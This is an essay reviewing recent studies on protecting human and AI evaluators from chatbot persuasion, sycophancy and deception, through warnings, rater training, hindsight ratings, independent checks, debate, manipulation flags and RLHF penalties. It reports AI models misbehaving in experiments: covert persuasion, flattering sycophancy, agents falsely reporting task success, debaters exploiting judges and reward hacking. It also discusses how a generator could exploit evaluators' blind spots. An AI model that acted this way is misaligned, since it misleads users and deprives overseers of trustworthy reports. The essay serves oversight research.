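Unlike a news post, a chatbot can fit its argument to what the reader has just said. Researchers have tested whether warnings and lessons protect people in such conversations, with conflicting results. In some trials, a few sentences of warning halved a chatbot's influence. In others, people trusted the chatbot less but followed it about as much as before.

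### Warnings that halved persuasion

In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) had 3,208 Americans discuss politics with a chatbot instructed to change their minds. In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the second, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 political topics with Grok 4.5. Some participants first read a short warning that language models make mistakes, can be prompted to persuade, and may present only one side of an issue.

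Without a warning, opinions moved 8.4 points in the chatbot's direction on a 100-point scale. The warning reduced this movement by 48.1% (95% interval, 37% to 60%), or by 2.1 points when the reduction is averaged in points. The two averages weight the topics differently, so one does not convert directly into the other. The evidence for the warning's effect is stronger in the first experiment (p = 0.001) than in the second, where the result for the same warning was borderline (p = 0.053).

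*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) compared two kinds of notice. Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure people know they are talking to an AI system. In the week before that rule took effect, 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies on behalf of a campaign. It was told to persuade with facts and to hide that it was trying to persuade.

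Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale among people who saw no label, and by 13.1 among those who saw a prominent "AI-generated" label. It rose by only 6.3 points when the label also quoted the chatbot's instructions. The plain label gave people almost no new information, since at least 98% of every group knew they had talked to an AI system. Nearly 30% of those who had seen no label remembered seeing one.

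The fuller notice made people argue back more and rate the conversation as more manipulative. But it contained several pieces of information, so we can't tell from the trial which of them caused these effects. People may have reacted more to learning that a campaign had told its chatbot to hide its purpose than to the purpose itself.

### Labels that changed trust but not influence

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested labels on the kind of chatbot that had made people feel more in the right about their personal conflicts. They had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their behaviour as justified. A banner stayed above the chat throughout. One version of the banner stated only that the chatbot was AI, another added that it might agree with users even when they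 were wrong, and a third also mentioned harm to relationships and well-being.

The table gives the difference from a group with no banner, in standard deviations.

| Measure | AI label | Sycophancy warning | Warning plus harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral trust in the chatbot | No clear change | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Perceived objectivity | No clear change | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Willingness to use it again | No clear change | −0.15 | −0.11 |
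| Feeling in the right | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | +0.03 | +0.06 | −0.01 |

The differences in the last two rows could all be due to chance. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that labels may give a false sense of protection, which matters because legislators are considering such labels.

The contrast between trust and influence is less sharp than this conclusion suggests. The fall of 0.11 in perceived objectivity was statistically significant and the fall of 0.09 in feeling in the right was not, but they are nearly the same size. The researchers had set 0.15 in advance as the smallest effect that would matter. For feeling in the right, the margins of error for the two explicit warnings include falls as large as 0.19 and 0.20, so a useful effect remains possible. The result for repairing the conflict is firmer, at least for the strongest warning, where the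 margin of error rules out any improvement above 0.09.

The trial also had no non-sycophantic chatbot for comparison, so we cannot express the result as a percentage of the chatbot's influence, as Orchinik and Rand did. If sycophancy raises people's sense of being in the right by 0.3 standard deviations, a warning that halved this influence would lower that sense by 0.15 standard deviations. The trial does not rule out an effect of that size.

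Ibrahim and colleagues also cite Marvel and Ju's *Inoculating citizens against sycophancy in large language models* (2026), in which warning labels did not stop a sycophantic chatbot from making people overconfident in political discussions.

Lessons have a mixed record too. Puppart and Aru (2025) found that a short AI literacy lesson did not reduce people's reliance on ChatGPT's incorrect recommendations. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, taught people about AI and prompt writing. Afterwards, the chatbot copied its users' wrong rankings less often, which improved its advice, but users' errors still appeared in its replies. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that a lesson improved how students managed their use of a chatbot in a science task.

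### Explaining the split

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that vague warnings may fail because they do not feel personally relevant. But Orchinik and Rand's general warning was just as vague, and it worked. Some participants in their second experiment also learned which side the chatbot would argue, but this made no detectable difference.

A better candidate is the direction of the argument. Orchinik and Rand's chatbot argued against the person's own view, except with people near the middle of the scale, for whom the direction was random. A sycophantic chatbot argues for the person's own view. According to PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*, participants in a series of experiments tended to see agreeing chatbots as unbiased and disagreeing ones as highly biased. A warning about one-sided information is harder to apply to a chatbot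 that seems fair than to one that already seems biased. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) also cites evidence that users are unlikely to notice sycophancy as it happens.

Marvel and Ju's result fits this explanation. Their conversations were political, like Orchinik and Rand's, so the failure of labels against sycophancy is not limited to personal conflicts. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's trial fits less well. Their chatbot argued for a set policy whatever the person thought of it, and they found no sign that the effect of revealing its purpose depended on the person's initial support for the policy. However, they name only anger and arguing back as outcomes for this test, not change in opinion.

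Ibrahim and colleagues also suggest that warnings affect people's reasoned opinion of a chatbot, while sycophancy works by making them feel understood. Consistent with this, their labels left that feeling unchanged. But in the experiments PsyPost describes, the agreeing chatbot's validation mainly explained why people enjoyed it, and its one-sided facts mainly explained why their attitudes became more extreme and more certain.

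The teacher and bioinformatician Aleksey Komissarov argues in *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) that people have to be fooled by an AI system, when little is at stake, before they learn when to trust one. He presents this as a hypothesis and has not tested it rigorously. It could explain why a banner fails, but the warnings that halved persuasion were also just a few sentences of text.

The direction of the argument is therefore the explanation with the most support, but that support comes only from comparing trials that also differ in topic, wording and measures. To test it properly, researchers would have to give the same warning to people talking to a chatbot that agrees with them and to people talking to one that disagrees.

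A warning label might help in training a reward model even if it doesn't change the rater's own beliefs. The strongest warning lowered people's ratings of the sycophantic replies by 0.14 standard deviations. However, if it lowered the ratings of honest replies just as much, the difference between the two in the reward model's training data would stay the same.

### Did people discount accurate advice too?

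A warning that makes people ignore chatbots in general would also make them miss good advice. In Orchinik and Rand's trial, general trust in AI fell by only 0.8 points out of 100, which could easily be chance. But general trust is a weak guide to whether people still listen when a chatbot is right. The trial did not test that, since it covered contested questions with reasonable arguments on both sides. Orchinik and Rand leave the effect on beneficial persuasion for future work.

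A warning that weakens the influence of right and wrong answers alike could lose much of a chatbot's benefit. Suppose a chatbot is right in three conversations out of four and moves people 8 points towards its answer each time. On average, it moves them 4 points towards the truth. A warning that halves every movement also halves the harm from each wrong answer, but it reduces the average gain to 2 points.

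This concern is realistic even with sycophantic chatbots. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports an experiment in which a measurably sycophantic model still improved people's accuracy on average when there was a right answer. Also, not everyone starts out too trusting. In *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025), students solving quiz problems ignored a correct suggestion and then answered wrongly in 46 cases (14.6%), but followed an incorrect one in only 13.

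### The same briefing for people and for models

In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) used both true and false claims to test whether a briefing made people better at telling them apart or just more suspicious. They first analysed 214,646 fact-checked claims in 51 languages and sorted the persuasion strategies into 13 groups, such as appeals to authority and to fear. The full briefing describes these groups, how common each is and which tend to occur together, and includes a reminder that a persuasive strategy does not prove a claim false.

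People and GPT-4o-mini received the briefing, with the model judging the claims while role-playing as various American adults. AI generated all the false claims. The main measure was the gap between the average ratings of true and false claims on a seven-point scale.

For GPT-4o-mini, the full briefing widened the gap in believability between true and false claims from 0.77 to 2.06 points. True claims became more believable and false ones less so, which general suspicion cannot explain. In the experiment with 749 people, the gap was only 0.23 points wider with the briefing than without it, which could be due to chance. The gap was 0.42 points wider for claims on unfamiliar topics and almost the same for familiar ones. People believed the true claims as much with the briefing as without it.

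The gain on unfamiliar claims is plausible, because people who know little about a topic have to rely more on how a claim is presented. But participants reported their familiarity after the briefing, which may have affected what they reported. A smaller share of people also completed the study in the groups that learned about the strategies (85%, compared with 92% in the other groups), so those who remained may have been more motivated.

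The reminder was essential for one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. When it learned about the strategies without the reminder, the gap between its belief in true claims and in false ones shrank from 0.88 to 0.44 points, because its belief in true claims fell while its belief in false ones stayed the same. With the reminder, the gap grew to 1.96 points.

### Training people who rate outputs

Developers can train paid raters for longer than they can train the public, and can test what the raters have learned. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) trained raters to choose the way a preference model assumes they do, not to catch deception. Reward learning relies on this model, a formula that links what people value to what they choose. If raters choose in some other way, the system infers their values incorrectly.

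In one study, raters compared short routes taken by a vehicle on a grid. The vehicle lost a point for each move and gained a point for each coin and 50 for reaching its destination. One group learned to prefer the route that had collected more points, a rule called partial return. Another learned to prefer the route whose decisions were closer to the best possible, a rule called regret. A route that collects a coin while leading away from the destination may be preferred under partial return but not under regret.

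Each group had 10 people, who practised with feedback and then compared 50 pairs of routes. Both trained groups followed their rule more closely than an untrained group. Raters who learned partial return on this task and then judged spaceship routes in a new setting still followed their rule better than untrained raters. Those taught regret did not, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect the harder rule had tired them out. Changing only the wording of the question, for example to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", had smaller effects.

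Raters who conformed better did not reliably produce better reward functions. In the original setting, training raters in regret led to reward functions that produced near-optimal driving more often, but training them in partial return led to worse ones. In the new setting, raters taught regret conformed no better than untrained raters, yet their choices produced better reward functions. Each group had about ten people, so some of these differences may be noise.

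Conformity to a preference model also differs from detecting deception. These raters knew what everything was worth and saw the whole route, so there was no deception to detect. The simulated evaluator in Lang and colleagues' work followed its preference model exactly, apart from random error, and still approved logs that concealed a failed installation. A rater who had learned to add up points would still have awarded them to the robot hand that only seemed to hold the ball. If raters share a blind spot, this kind of training could even make their choices reflect it more consistently.

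To find out whether training helps raters detect deception, researchers would have to give raters outputs with known errors and measure false acceptances and false rejections before and after training. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did not do this because they were studying a different problem.

### Inoculating machine evaluators

AI models also judge messages and outputs, and developers can warn them by adding text to their prompts. Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested such warnings in *Beyond Belief* on AI assistants that had to decide whether to act on a message. The assistants were not scoring outputs for training, so the results apply to reward learning only by analogy.

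GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini generated false notices, such as a fake demand for a payment or a false change of venue. The study used 196 of these and paired each with a legitimate one. An assistant rated how credible the notice was. The user then asked it to do what the notice required, using simulated tools. Before the rating, some assistants had received a forewarning that urgent messages about deadlines, accounts or fees are often fraudulent. Others had received a prebunk, which added a misleading example and a refutation to the warning. The table gives the results for one of the two prebunks.

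| Model | Harmful actions, no defence | With forewarning | With prebunk | Correct actions, no defence → forewarning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75% | 53% | 62% | 96% → 78% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 83% | 79% | 81% | 99% → 97% |
| Qwen3 14B | 99% | 97% | 99% | 100% → 100% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 72% | 52% | 56% | 99% → 92% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 29% | 7% | 16% | 89% → 48% |

Neither prebunk did better than the plain forewarning with any model, so the added examples didn't help here. The forewarning also had a drawback, because with it Gemini 3.6 Flash avoided most of the harmful actions but failed to carry out about half of the legitimate ones.

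In a further test with 204 real scams and false claims, the prebunk lowered Llama's rate of harmful actions from 0.775 to 0.564, but it also lowered the rate of correct actions on genuine requests from 0.975 to 0.911. This looks like a good tradeoff, but the result comes from a single run, and the same prebunk barely changed Gemma 2 9B's rate of harmful actions (0.868 to 0.853).

With no defence, the assistants carried out between 27% and 99% of the false notices they had rated untrustworthy. The forewarning and both prebunks made every model better at telling false notices from legitimate ones, but Qwen3's actions hardly changed. Better discrimination therefore improves a machine evaluator's decisions only if those decisions depend on what it has noticed.

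Many of the false notices concerned schedules, places or procedures that the assistant could not check. Without a defence, the four models other than Gemini acted on 93% to 99% of these notices. They failed largely because they lacked evidence, so a warning can make the assistant more cautious but cannot help it identify which notices are false.

Training the model itself had a larger effect. Kanaan and colleagues trained Llama to refuse 249 false notices and carry out 249 legitimate ones. The rate of harmful actions on the real attacks fell to 0.273, and the rate of correct actions remained at 0.966. But when the researchers left out the question about credibility, the rate of harmful actions rose to 0.709. Much of the protection therefore depended on asking the model to judge the message first.

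### When the generator adapts

The trials so far tested people and models against generators that did not learn from their judgements. Guo and colleagues came closest to testing an opponent that adapts, by giving their list of persuasion strategies to the generator as well. Simulated people without a briefing then rated its false claims 2.94 for believability on the seven-point scale, up from 2.68. Those given the full briefing rated these claims 0.32 points below the original level. Unlike a generator in RLHF, however, this one had only read the list and received no feedback on which claims the briefed judges believed.

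Suppose a generator makes two types of error, A and B, in equal numbers. Evaluators catch 50% of A errors and 30% of B errors, so they miss 60% overall. Training raises the share of A errors they catch to 90% but leaves B at 30%. If the mix of errors stays the same, as it would in a trial with a fixed set of outputs, they now miss 40% overall, and the training looks like a clear success.

The mix of A and B errors will change if the generator learns from the evaluators' verdicts, because the evaluators now approve B errors far more often than A errors. If the generator ends up making only B errors, the evaluators will miss 70% of its errors, the same share they would have missed without the training.

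Training the evaluators can speed up this shift. Suppose each round of generator training makes a type of error more common in proportion to how often evaluators accept it. With untrained evaluators, who accept 50% of A errors and 70% of B errors, the share of B errors rises from 50% to 58% after one round. With trained evaluators, who accept only 10% of A errors but still accept 70% of B errors, the share rises to 88%. The trained evaluators then miss 62.5% of errors and the untrained ones 61.7%, so the trained evaluators no longer have an advantage.

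The example leaves out correct outputs. If the generator can learn to replace its A errors with correct answers, training evaluators to catch A errors brings a lasting benefit. The outcome depends on whether the generator can more easily reach a correct answer or a B error.

Propagandists drop tricks that stop working, much as training removes them from a model, but nobody automatically adjusts each news article in response to thousands of readers' verdicts. Ordinary users of a finished chatbot are more like news readers, because the model is not being trained while they talk to it. What they have learned about spotting deception stays useful at least until a developer trains a new version, perhaps on their own ratings.

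Developers could respond by retraining their raters whenever the generator's errors change. They would need examples of the new errors, but their raters usually miss B errors. Developers would have to find these errors another way, such as through tests, records of what the generator did, or experts with enough time to check.

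## Changing the evidence the evaluator sees

OpenAI's white lines gave the people judging the robot hand better evidence. Researchers have since tried to do the same for people judging chatbots and software agents. Some show the evaluator the outcome or have someone else check the work. Others split up the question, interrupt the evaluator, or bring in another AI model to argue or warn of problems. Outcomes and independent checks give the evaluator new facts, while a second AI model mostly adds more text, which can also mislead.

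### Rating after the outcome

In ordinary RLHF, a person might rate a shopping assistant as soon as the conversation ends. The rating then depends on how well they expect the purchase to turn out, and the assistant has just shaped that expectation. *RLHS*, short for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, puts the outcome before the rating:

1. The user talks to the assistant and decides what to buy, if anything.
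2. Another model simulates what happens next, such as whether the television has the resolution the user needs.
3. The evaluator sees this outcome and then rates the conversation.

An immediate rating reflects the foresight value, the average benefit of the decision under the user's beliefs after the conversation. A hindsight rating reflects the average benefit according to the simulator, which need not take the conversation as input.

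Suppose a suitable television is worth 1 point to the user, an unsuitable one −1 and no purchase 0. The assistant falsely claims that a television is suitable, which leaves the user 90% sure that it is. The foresight value of buying it is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8, so the false claim scores better than an honest answer that leads to no purchase. If a simulator instead gives the television a 20% chance of being suitable, the purchase is worth −0.6 and the honest answer scores better.

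*RLHS* argues that even an inaccurate simulator gives the assistant no incentive to distort the facts, because the simulator's errors don't depend on what the assistant said. But the assistant still influences what the user buys. If the simulator wrongly puts the chance at 60%, it values the purchase at 0.2, and the assistant is again rewarded for talking the user into it. Hindsight removes the reward for raising false hopes, but the advice will be good only if the simulator is reasonably accurate.

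The researchers trained assistants based on Llama 2 and Llama 3 to advise on shopping, restaurants and university courses. The assistant could see a table of prices and features that the user could not. A larger Llama model played both the user and the evaluator, and the researchers collected 11,000 comparisons for each task. With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose during training while the true benefit to users fell. In one shopping experiment the benefit fell below zero, which is worse than buying nothing. With hindsight ratings, both satisfaction and benefit rose. When a user needed a television with 8K resolution, the assistant trained on immediate ratings claimed that two of the options had it, while the assistant trained on hindsight ratings correctly answered that none did.

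Two hundred people then tried the two Llama 3 shopping assistants.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings in hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People's immediate ratings of the two assistants were similar, although one left the average user worse off than if they had bought nothing.

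The method worked well here, but under favourable conditions. A simulated evaluator provided the training ratings, so only the final test involved people. Each purchase could be checked for suitability against a table of features, which isn't available for most advice. In the human study, only buyers learned anything afterwards. Someone the assistant had wrongly talked out of a good purchase would never have found out, so this kind of feedback cannot penalise needless caution.

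### Letting someone else check the work

An AI agent that changes flight bookings can report a change when the booking system shows none. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, called this "false success" and looked for it in 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations with eight families of models. Software compared the final state of each system with the correct one, so the check did not rely on the agent's report.

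In the airline and retail tasks, only the agent could change anything in the system. It falsely claimed success in 45% of the airline tasks it failed and 48% of the retail tasks it failed. In the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently, the figure was 3%.

Advani does not treat this result as proof of cause and effect, though it looks like strong support for independent checks. Only one group of tasks allowed such checks, and it produced just 15 false successes among 442 failures. Telecom tasks also differ from bookings and refunds in other ways. Advani identified false claims by searching the agent's last message for typical phrases, such as one announcing a refund, and these may suit some tasks better than others. A customer who can check may also tell the agent that the problem persists, and the agent might then stop claiming success simply because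 it had learned of the failure.

The rate also varied by model, from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for a version of Qwen3 across all the customer-service tasks. In a separate set of tasks, coding agents operated apps for music, shopping and payments, then recorded whether they had succeeded. They recorded success in 75.8% of 1,879 failed runs. That figure is not comparable with the others, because the models were older and Advani excluded both runs with no recorded status and types of agent that always report success.

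More evidence helps only if the evaluator uses it. Advani asked AI judges to separate false successes from real ones and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 0.58 when it read the whole conversation. Giving it the correct task specification to compare against raised the score to 0.63. Deleting the agent's confident closing message helped about as much, raising the score to 0.64.

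### Breaking a question into smaller ones

Evaluators can't look up whether an argument is sound or an assistant has behaved suspiciously. An evaluator who can't answer such a question directly might still be able to answer parts of it. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) compared splitting questions into parts with showing people a model's best guesses. They used the questions that OpenAI's GPT-5-mini was least confident in answering, which covered specialist knowledge, long texts and the detection of deceptive assistants.

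One group saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, before giving their own. For another group, the model split the question into smaller tasks, about nine on average, and gave an answer and a confidence level for each. People in this group had to answer the tasks where the model's confidence was below 80%, about one in five tasks. The model then combined all the answers into a final one.

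| Condition | Accuracy where the model was right (46 questions) | Accuracy where the model was wrong (76 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 43.5% | 19.3% |
| With the model's two likeliest answers | 60.9% | 24.6% |
| With subtasks | 35.8% | 20.5% |

People clearly benefited from seeing the model's answers only when the model was right. When it was wrong, the 5.3-point gain could be due to chance, and people still adopted its suggestion 61% of the time. This is a problem for oversight because an evaluator is most useful when the model has made a mistake.

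Subtasks worked best on questions made up of separate facts that people could look up. On 20 such questions, the majority answer was right 55% of the time with subtasks, compared with 45% for people alone and 30% for the model alone. But the subtask method got all 17 deception questions wrong, while the majority answer from unaided people was right on nine. In one transcript, an AI tutor discussed gardening while trying to get its user to click a malicious link. GPT-5-mini turned the transcript into ten tasks on topics such as weeds, ground cover and keeping cats away. None of the tasks was to check whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

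Xu and colleagues suggest better instructions for splitting up such questions, which might well fix this case. Even then, whoever splits the question also decides what the evaluator looks at. If developers leave the splitting to the model under suspicion, the model controls the evidence again. Xu and colleagues also suggest that subtasks reduce over-reliance because people answer without seeing the model's answers, but the interface they describe shows those answers on the screen.

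### Making people think before they accept

An easier approach is to leave the evidence unchanged and make people examine it. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested this on 214 people who reviewed AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained a planted error. Before giving their final verdict, one group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. Another had to pick the most critical step and consider what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group did both exercises, and a fourth just clicked "Proceed".

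People missed the planted errors least often after the assumptions exercise and most often after the what-if exercise. The difference between these two was the only statistically reliable one in over-reliance. Neither exercise differed reliably from clicking "Proceed".

Ghosh and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the assumptions exercise was the most effective at reducing over-reliance. But in their own adjusted analysis, people who did the exercise had less than half the odds of accurate feedback that the "Proceed" group had (odds ratio 0.45). The trial therefore gives little reason to think that either exercise is better than none. People's impressions were also a poor guide, as they rated the what-if exercise the more helpful of the two.

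### Flagging manipulation during the conversation

A general warning leaves users to work out which replies to suspect, but an interface that monitors the conversation can flag them. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, built one with an animated dog that barks when a separate AI model detects manipulation. In their experiment, 150 people planned a trip and researched a presentation with a chatbot that tried to steer them at ten points. For example, it warmly recommended a hotel with lower ratings and a higher price than the alternative.

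Without any help, people followed 71.7% of the steered recommendations. This fell to 53.7% when the dog raised a warning that they could dismiss, and the share who chose the worse hotel fell from 50% to 13%. Participants who had to write a reply to each warning before continuing followed 63.0%, which was not reliably different from either of the other groups, so requiring more thought again had no clear benefit.

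The dismissable warnings changed what people did without making them any more likely to flag manipulative replies themselves. Poonsiriwong and colleagues infer that people can resist manipulation without explicitly recognising it. The warnings may also have made people reluctant to accept any suggestion at that moment. The measure covers only steered recommendations, and accepting one was not always a mistake, since a suggestion that follows a compliment can still be good. The dog also barked at about four replies per person that were scripted to contain no manipulation, out of 28 replies in total.

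In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Rogers and colleagues (2026) tested more detailed flags. They had 488 people seek advice from a chatbot with a hidden harmful aim, such as pushing them towards risky financial decisions. After the chatbot's third reply, some participants saw a notice that it might be manipulating them, and from then on the interface tagged each manipulative reply. They could open a tagged reply to see the manipulative phrase highlighted, with an explanation of the tactic and the aim it might serve. People without these flags moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's aim on a 100-point scale, compared with 3.3 points for people with them.

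This 78% reduction is larger than those from general warnings, but the flags came from the chatbot's own plan, in which it chose a tactic before writing each reply. A real interface would have to infer the tactic from the text. When Smith and colleagues tried this with a language model, its labels hardly agreed with those of human annotators, who agreed only moderately with each other.

The trial included only manipulative chatbots, so it did not test whether people would also turn against an honest chatbot that the interface had flagged by mistake. It does show that accurate flags can protect people, but nobody yet knows how to produce them reliably from the conversation alone.

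### Debate and critique

The flags in these interfaces warn users but don't give them the other side of the argument. In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed having two AI systems argue for opposing answers while a person or a weaker model judges. Each debater gains by exposing what the other has left out, so debate could counter the one-sided selection of evidence, which can mislead even a perfect reasoner.

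Early results on debate were mixed. According to the review in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates between strong models helped weaker judges when only the debaters could read the source text. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that debate did not consistently help when the judges had the same information as the debaters.

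Carro and colleagues ran new experiments with 507 people. They chose ten scientific and technological topics that few people know well, such as mirror life, and wrote pairs of true and false statements about them. Some participants picked the statement they believed, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and picked again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. For comparison, other participants questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for either the true statement or the false one.

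| Evidence | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The gain from debate was statistically reliable, but the people who read debates started out ten points lower than the others. They finished about nine points ahead, at 57.6%, which is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Combining several judges' verdicts by weighted voting did better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. When Carro and colleagues asked people about a related point that the debate had not covered, accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, which could be due to chance.

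A single adviser that argues for the wrong side can lead people to abandon a correct answer. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with mainstream views on COVID-19 judged factual claims about the disease. They switched from the right answer to the wrong one in 22.9% of sessions with a single adviser, compared with 8.6% of sessions with debate, where an opponent argued the other side.

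Debate was less reliable with AI judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. When copies of the same AI model discussed a debate as a group, a minority with the right answer gave in to the majority more often than a minority with the wrong one.

Critique is a simpler arrangement, in which the evaluator sees an output with a list of its alleged faults and can check each one. In 2024, McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticise computer code. Its critiques helped people find real bugs, but it also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with the model reported fewer false bugs than the model did alone. A bad critic leads evaluators to reject good work, which is a different kind of mistake from the one a bad adviser causes.

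All these tests measured the judge's accuracy on arguments from models that were not learning from its verdicts. Two studies from 2026, which Carro and colleagues also review, used debate in training. Kenton and colleagues found less reward hacking with debate than with ordinary AI feedback. Wells and colleagues found that debate training improved accuracy on mathematical problems, but their debaters also learned to exploit the judge. An opponent can expose a false argument, but the debaters are still rewarded for persuading the judge.

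### Paying for better evidence

Careful judgements take time. Carro and colleagues' debates are up to 600 words long, and the unaided participants in Xu and colleagues' study took about three minutes per question. At that pace, 10,000 judgements would take about 500 hours. They would take about 11 hours at the four seconds or so that evaluators spent on each pair of robot clips in 2017.

Developers therefore have to decide how to divide a budget between cheap judgements and careful ones. Mallen and Belrose studied this trade-off in 2024 by training classifiers on labels that varied in cost and quality. Depending on the budget and the task, the best choice was many cheap labels, fewer good ones, or a mixture. Cheap labels are poor value when evaluators share a blind spot, which even a few full checks may reveal.

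Developers can catch more false claims with the same number of full checks by choosing carefully which claims to check. Advani trained a simple program to recognise word patterns that accompany false claims of success. Suppose an agent claims success in 1,000 conversations and about 70 of the claims are false, roughly the proportion in Advani's data. Checking 100 claims at random would expose about seven false ones, while checking the 100 that the program ranks as most suspicious would expose about 50.

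Advani reports that the best AI judge would find only 13% of false successes at the same rate of checking, compared with the program's 72%. The comparison is unfair to the judge because Advani tested it on a sample in which almost half the claims were false. Even a perfect judge that flagged a tenth of that sample could have found only about 21% of the false claims. The program did considerably worse when Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse. Rewording the agent's final message in a more confident style changed the program's verdict in about a fifth to a quarter of cases. A generator trained against such a program could probably learn to avoid the wording it flags.

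Random checks are harder to avoid because no wording escapes them. Suppose an agent that has failed a task earns 0 points for admitting it and 1 point for an unchecked claim of success. A full check exposes the false claim and costs the agent L points. If developers check a share q of all claims, a false claim earns on average

(1 − q) × 1 − q × L,

which is below zero when q is greater than 1 / (1 + L). With a penalty of 1 point, developers would have to check more than half of all claims. With a penalty of 9 points, they need to check just over a tenth.

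This works only if the penalty falls on the particular claim that failed the check. If developers instead use the results to train a reward model that receives only the agent's final message, it may be unable to distinguish true claims of success from false ones, so it gives both the same average score. That score is 0.8 if four in five claims are true, and true claims score 1 while false ones average 0. Claiming success after a failure then still scores higher than admitting the failure. To prevent this, the reward model would need the full record of what the agent did. The checks must also be unpredictable, since an agent that can tell when it will be checked need only be honest then.

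For some tasks, a full check is impossible. The effects of career advice may take decades to appear, and nobody can observe what would have happened if the person had ignored it. Developers can simulate the missing outcome, as *RLHS* does, but then they have no real outcome to test the simulator against. Much of debate's appeal is that it doesn't need an outcome. But researchers can measure its accuracy only on questions with known answers, so anyone who relies on it for other questions has to assume that judges are no easier to mislead on those.

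## Constraining the model instead

Developers can also change what the generator learns from the evaluators' verdicts, without changing the evaluators or their evidence. For example, they can penalise a fault that evaluators tend to approve, or reward the generator separately for admitting that it failed. A less intuitive method is to ask the generator for the bad behaviour during training, so that it does not learn to behave that way by default.

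### A penalty on agreement

Shapira and colleagues also derived the smallest correction that stops RLHF from amplifying sycophancy. They require the trained model to agree with false beliefs no more often than the base model did. Among the policies that meet this condition, they choose the one closest to the policy that ordinary RLHF would produce, measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

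Their Theorem 6 shows that developers can get this policy by running ordinary RLHF and subtracting a penalty, λ, from the reward of every reply that agrees with a false belief:

λ = max(0, (1/β) × log(M_agree / M_correct)).

β is the strength of optimisation, as before. M_agree is the average of exp(β × reward) over the base model's agreeing replies, and M_correct is the same average over its corrections.

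In the invented example where every agreeing reply scored 0.5 more than every correction, the ratio of the two averages is exp(0.5 × β), so the penalty is 0.5 for any β. With this penalty, both kinds of reply score the same, so at β = 4 agreement stays at 30% instead of rising to 76%. The penalty is 0.5 whenever the two sets of scores differ only by a shift of 0.5. Otherwise, it depends on β. In the version where 5% of corrections were excellent and scored 2, the penalty is about 0.22 at β = 1. At β = 4 it is zero, because the excellent corrections already push agreement down.

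The penalty lowers the probability of all agreeing replies by the same factor, so the relative probabilities among those replies, and among the corrections, stay as RLHF left them. It also doesn't remove the base model's sycophancy, so a model that agreed 30% of the time before RLHF may still do so afterward.

Shapira and colleagues proved this result but did not train a model with the penalty, and they describe the remedy as theoretical. A separate penalty for every prompt would be impractical, so they suggest a single one for all prompts that express a false belief. This would limit agreement only on average, so agreement could still rise on some prompts. Developers would also need to know which beliefs are false, because penalising all agreement would teach the model to contradict users who are right.

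Papadatos and Freedman (2024) tried something similar earlier, in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*. They trained a probe on a reward model's internal activity to score each reply for sycophancy, then subtracted a multiple of that score from the reward. To test this, they had a chatbot comment on 300 poems, with or without the user saying they liked or disliked the poem. The chatbot wrote up to 32 comments per request, and they kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of candidates grew, the user's opinion swayed the chosen comments more under the ordinary reward but less under the penalized one.

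This chatbot never learned from the penalised reward, so it could not adapt to the probe. Carneiro's *Do Persona Vectors Track Sycophancy Under RL Fine-Tuning?*, a Stanford student project, added a sycophancy probe to the reward for reinforcement learning. The probe's reading fell more than one standard deviation below the base model's, but an AI judge's rating of how deferential the replies were did not change significantly. The project covered one model and one task, and Carneiro does not conclude that such penalties are a bad idea. The experiment does show that results from picking among finished replies may not carry over to training.

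### Lie detectors in training

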